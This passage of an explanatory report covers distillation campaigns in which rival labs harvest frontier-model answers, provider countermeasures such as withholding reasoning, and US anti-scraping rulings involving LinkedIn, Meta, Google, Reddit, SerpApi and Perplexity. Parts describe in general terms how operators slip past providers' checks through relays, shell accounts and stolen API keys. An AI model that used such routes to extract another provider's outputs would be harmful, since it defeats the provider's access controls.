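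Distillers also need more material than many scrapers do. The bot in the Amadeus decoy experiment sent only about 410 requests a day, whereas even DeepSeek's relatively small campaign involved over 150,000 exchanges. A larger campaign gives the provider more chances to notice unusual activity, and one mistake may expose many linked accounts. This advantage is smaller when an operator wants to copy only a narrow ability. Some operators may also work with much less material, since the OpenAI campaign involved 16,000 prompts in two days.

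Recent models are especially valuable to distillers. According to the American agencies' advisory, StepFun collected answers from several versions of GPT-5, up to GPT-5.2, between late 2025 and early 2026, and Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some of the advisory's dates cannot be right. For example, it states that DeepSeek was using Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September. The general pattern still fits MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

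Airline fares go out of date even faster than AI models do, but an airline has to show its current fares to every potential passenger. An AI provider can restrict a new model to verified customers for the first few weeks, when the model's answers are worth most to a rival. This would reduce the provider's revenue and annoy honest new customers, who could use only older models during that time.

A provider's most durable advantage is probably its control over what the model reveals. Google has to show searchers the same results that scrapers want. An AI provider can sell an answer while withholding the reasoning that produced it, so a relay has no reasoning to resell. If Anthropic's October measures had cut the useful share of what distillers collect by 90 per cent, the example cost would have risen from 5.6 to 56 cents.

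The actual effect is probably much smaller, since operators can still train on summaries and on final answers, which providers can't withhold because customers pay for them.

### What courts have given anti-scraping plaintiffs

Website owners have also turned to the courts, with mixed results. In 2017, LinkedIn demanded that hiQ Labs, an analytics company, stop collecting public LinkedIn profiles, which it used to help employers predict which workers might leave. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled in 2019 and again in 2022 that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. But in November 2022 a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

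Meta had less success with its contract claim against Bright Data, a company that sells proxies and scraped data. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not forbid Bright Data from collecting public data while logged out. Meta dropped the case the following month.

Google instead sued under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. It sought between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case on 20 July 2026, holding that SearchGuard could not qualify as such technology where a results page contained nothing copyrighted. Where a page did include a copyrighted image, Google had not alleged facts showing that the image's owner had authorised the use of SearchGuard to protect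 it.

PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms* (2026) reports that Google filed a new complaint on 10 August that focused on permission from copyright owners. In *Google Tried Again. We're Moving to Dismiss Their Claims a Second Time*, SerpApi objected that none of the four agreements Google relied on mentioned anti-bot technology, and that the only specific content Google identified was two old photographs of baseball players. The judge dismissed the new complaint in November and gave Google until the end of the month to amend it again. According to Schwartz, the ruling did not declare SerpApi's scraping lawful.

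A New York court reached a different result about the same technology. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google. It accuses SerpApi of getting past SearchGuard to copy those posts from search results, and Perplexity of using SerpApi's tool to do so. The court let most of Reddit's DMCA claims proceed, though Reddit still has to prove them, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The court rejected the argument that SearchGuard cannot control access because people can still see the pages, and compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only a home's residents. Reddit also gave details of its licence terms, which Google had failed to do. The court dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment because federal copyright law overrides them.

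Amazon initially obtained an injunction under the CFAA to stop Perplexity's browsing agent from using its shop on customers' behalf. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others supported Perplexity on appeal. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction, reasoning that Perplexity does not itself "access" Amazon's computers through its agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

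None of these cases involved a model API, so any lesson for AI providers is an inference. Contract law looks like providers' best option, because every API customer has an account and has accepted the provider's terms, so they could not use Bright Data's defence that it was logged out. But the customer who accepted the terms may be a relay or a shell company, and the provider may struggle to prove that a lab in another country was behind the account or to collect damages there.

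Copyright is less promising. American courts require a work to have a human author, so model-generated text may have no copyright. If a provider accused an operator of circumventing the encryption around a model's reasoning, it might face the same objection as Google, that the technology protects nothing copyrighted.

The CFAA may be more useful against operators who use stolen API keys or hijacked sessions. The Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ partly because LinkedIn's public profiles were open to anyone, but a model API requires a key, and the owner of a stolen key has not given the operator permission to use it.
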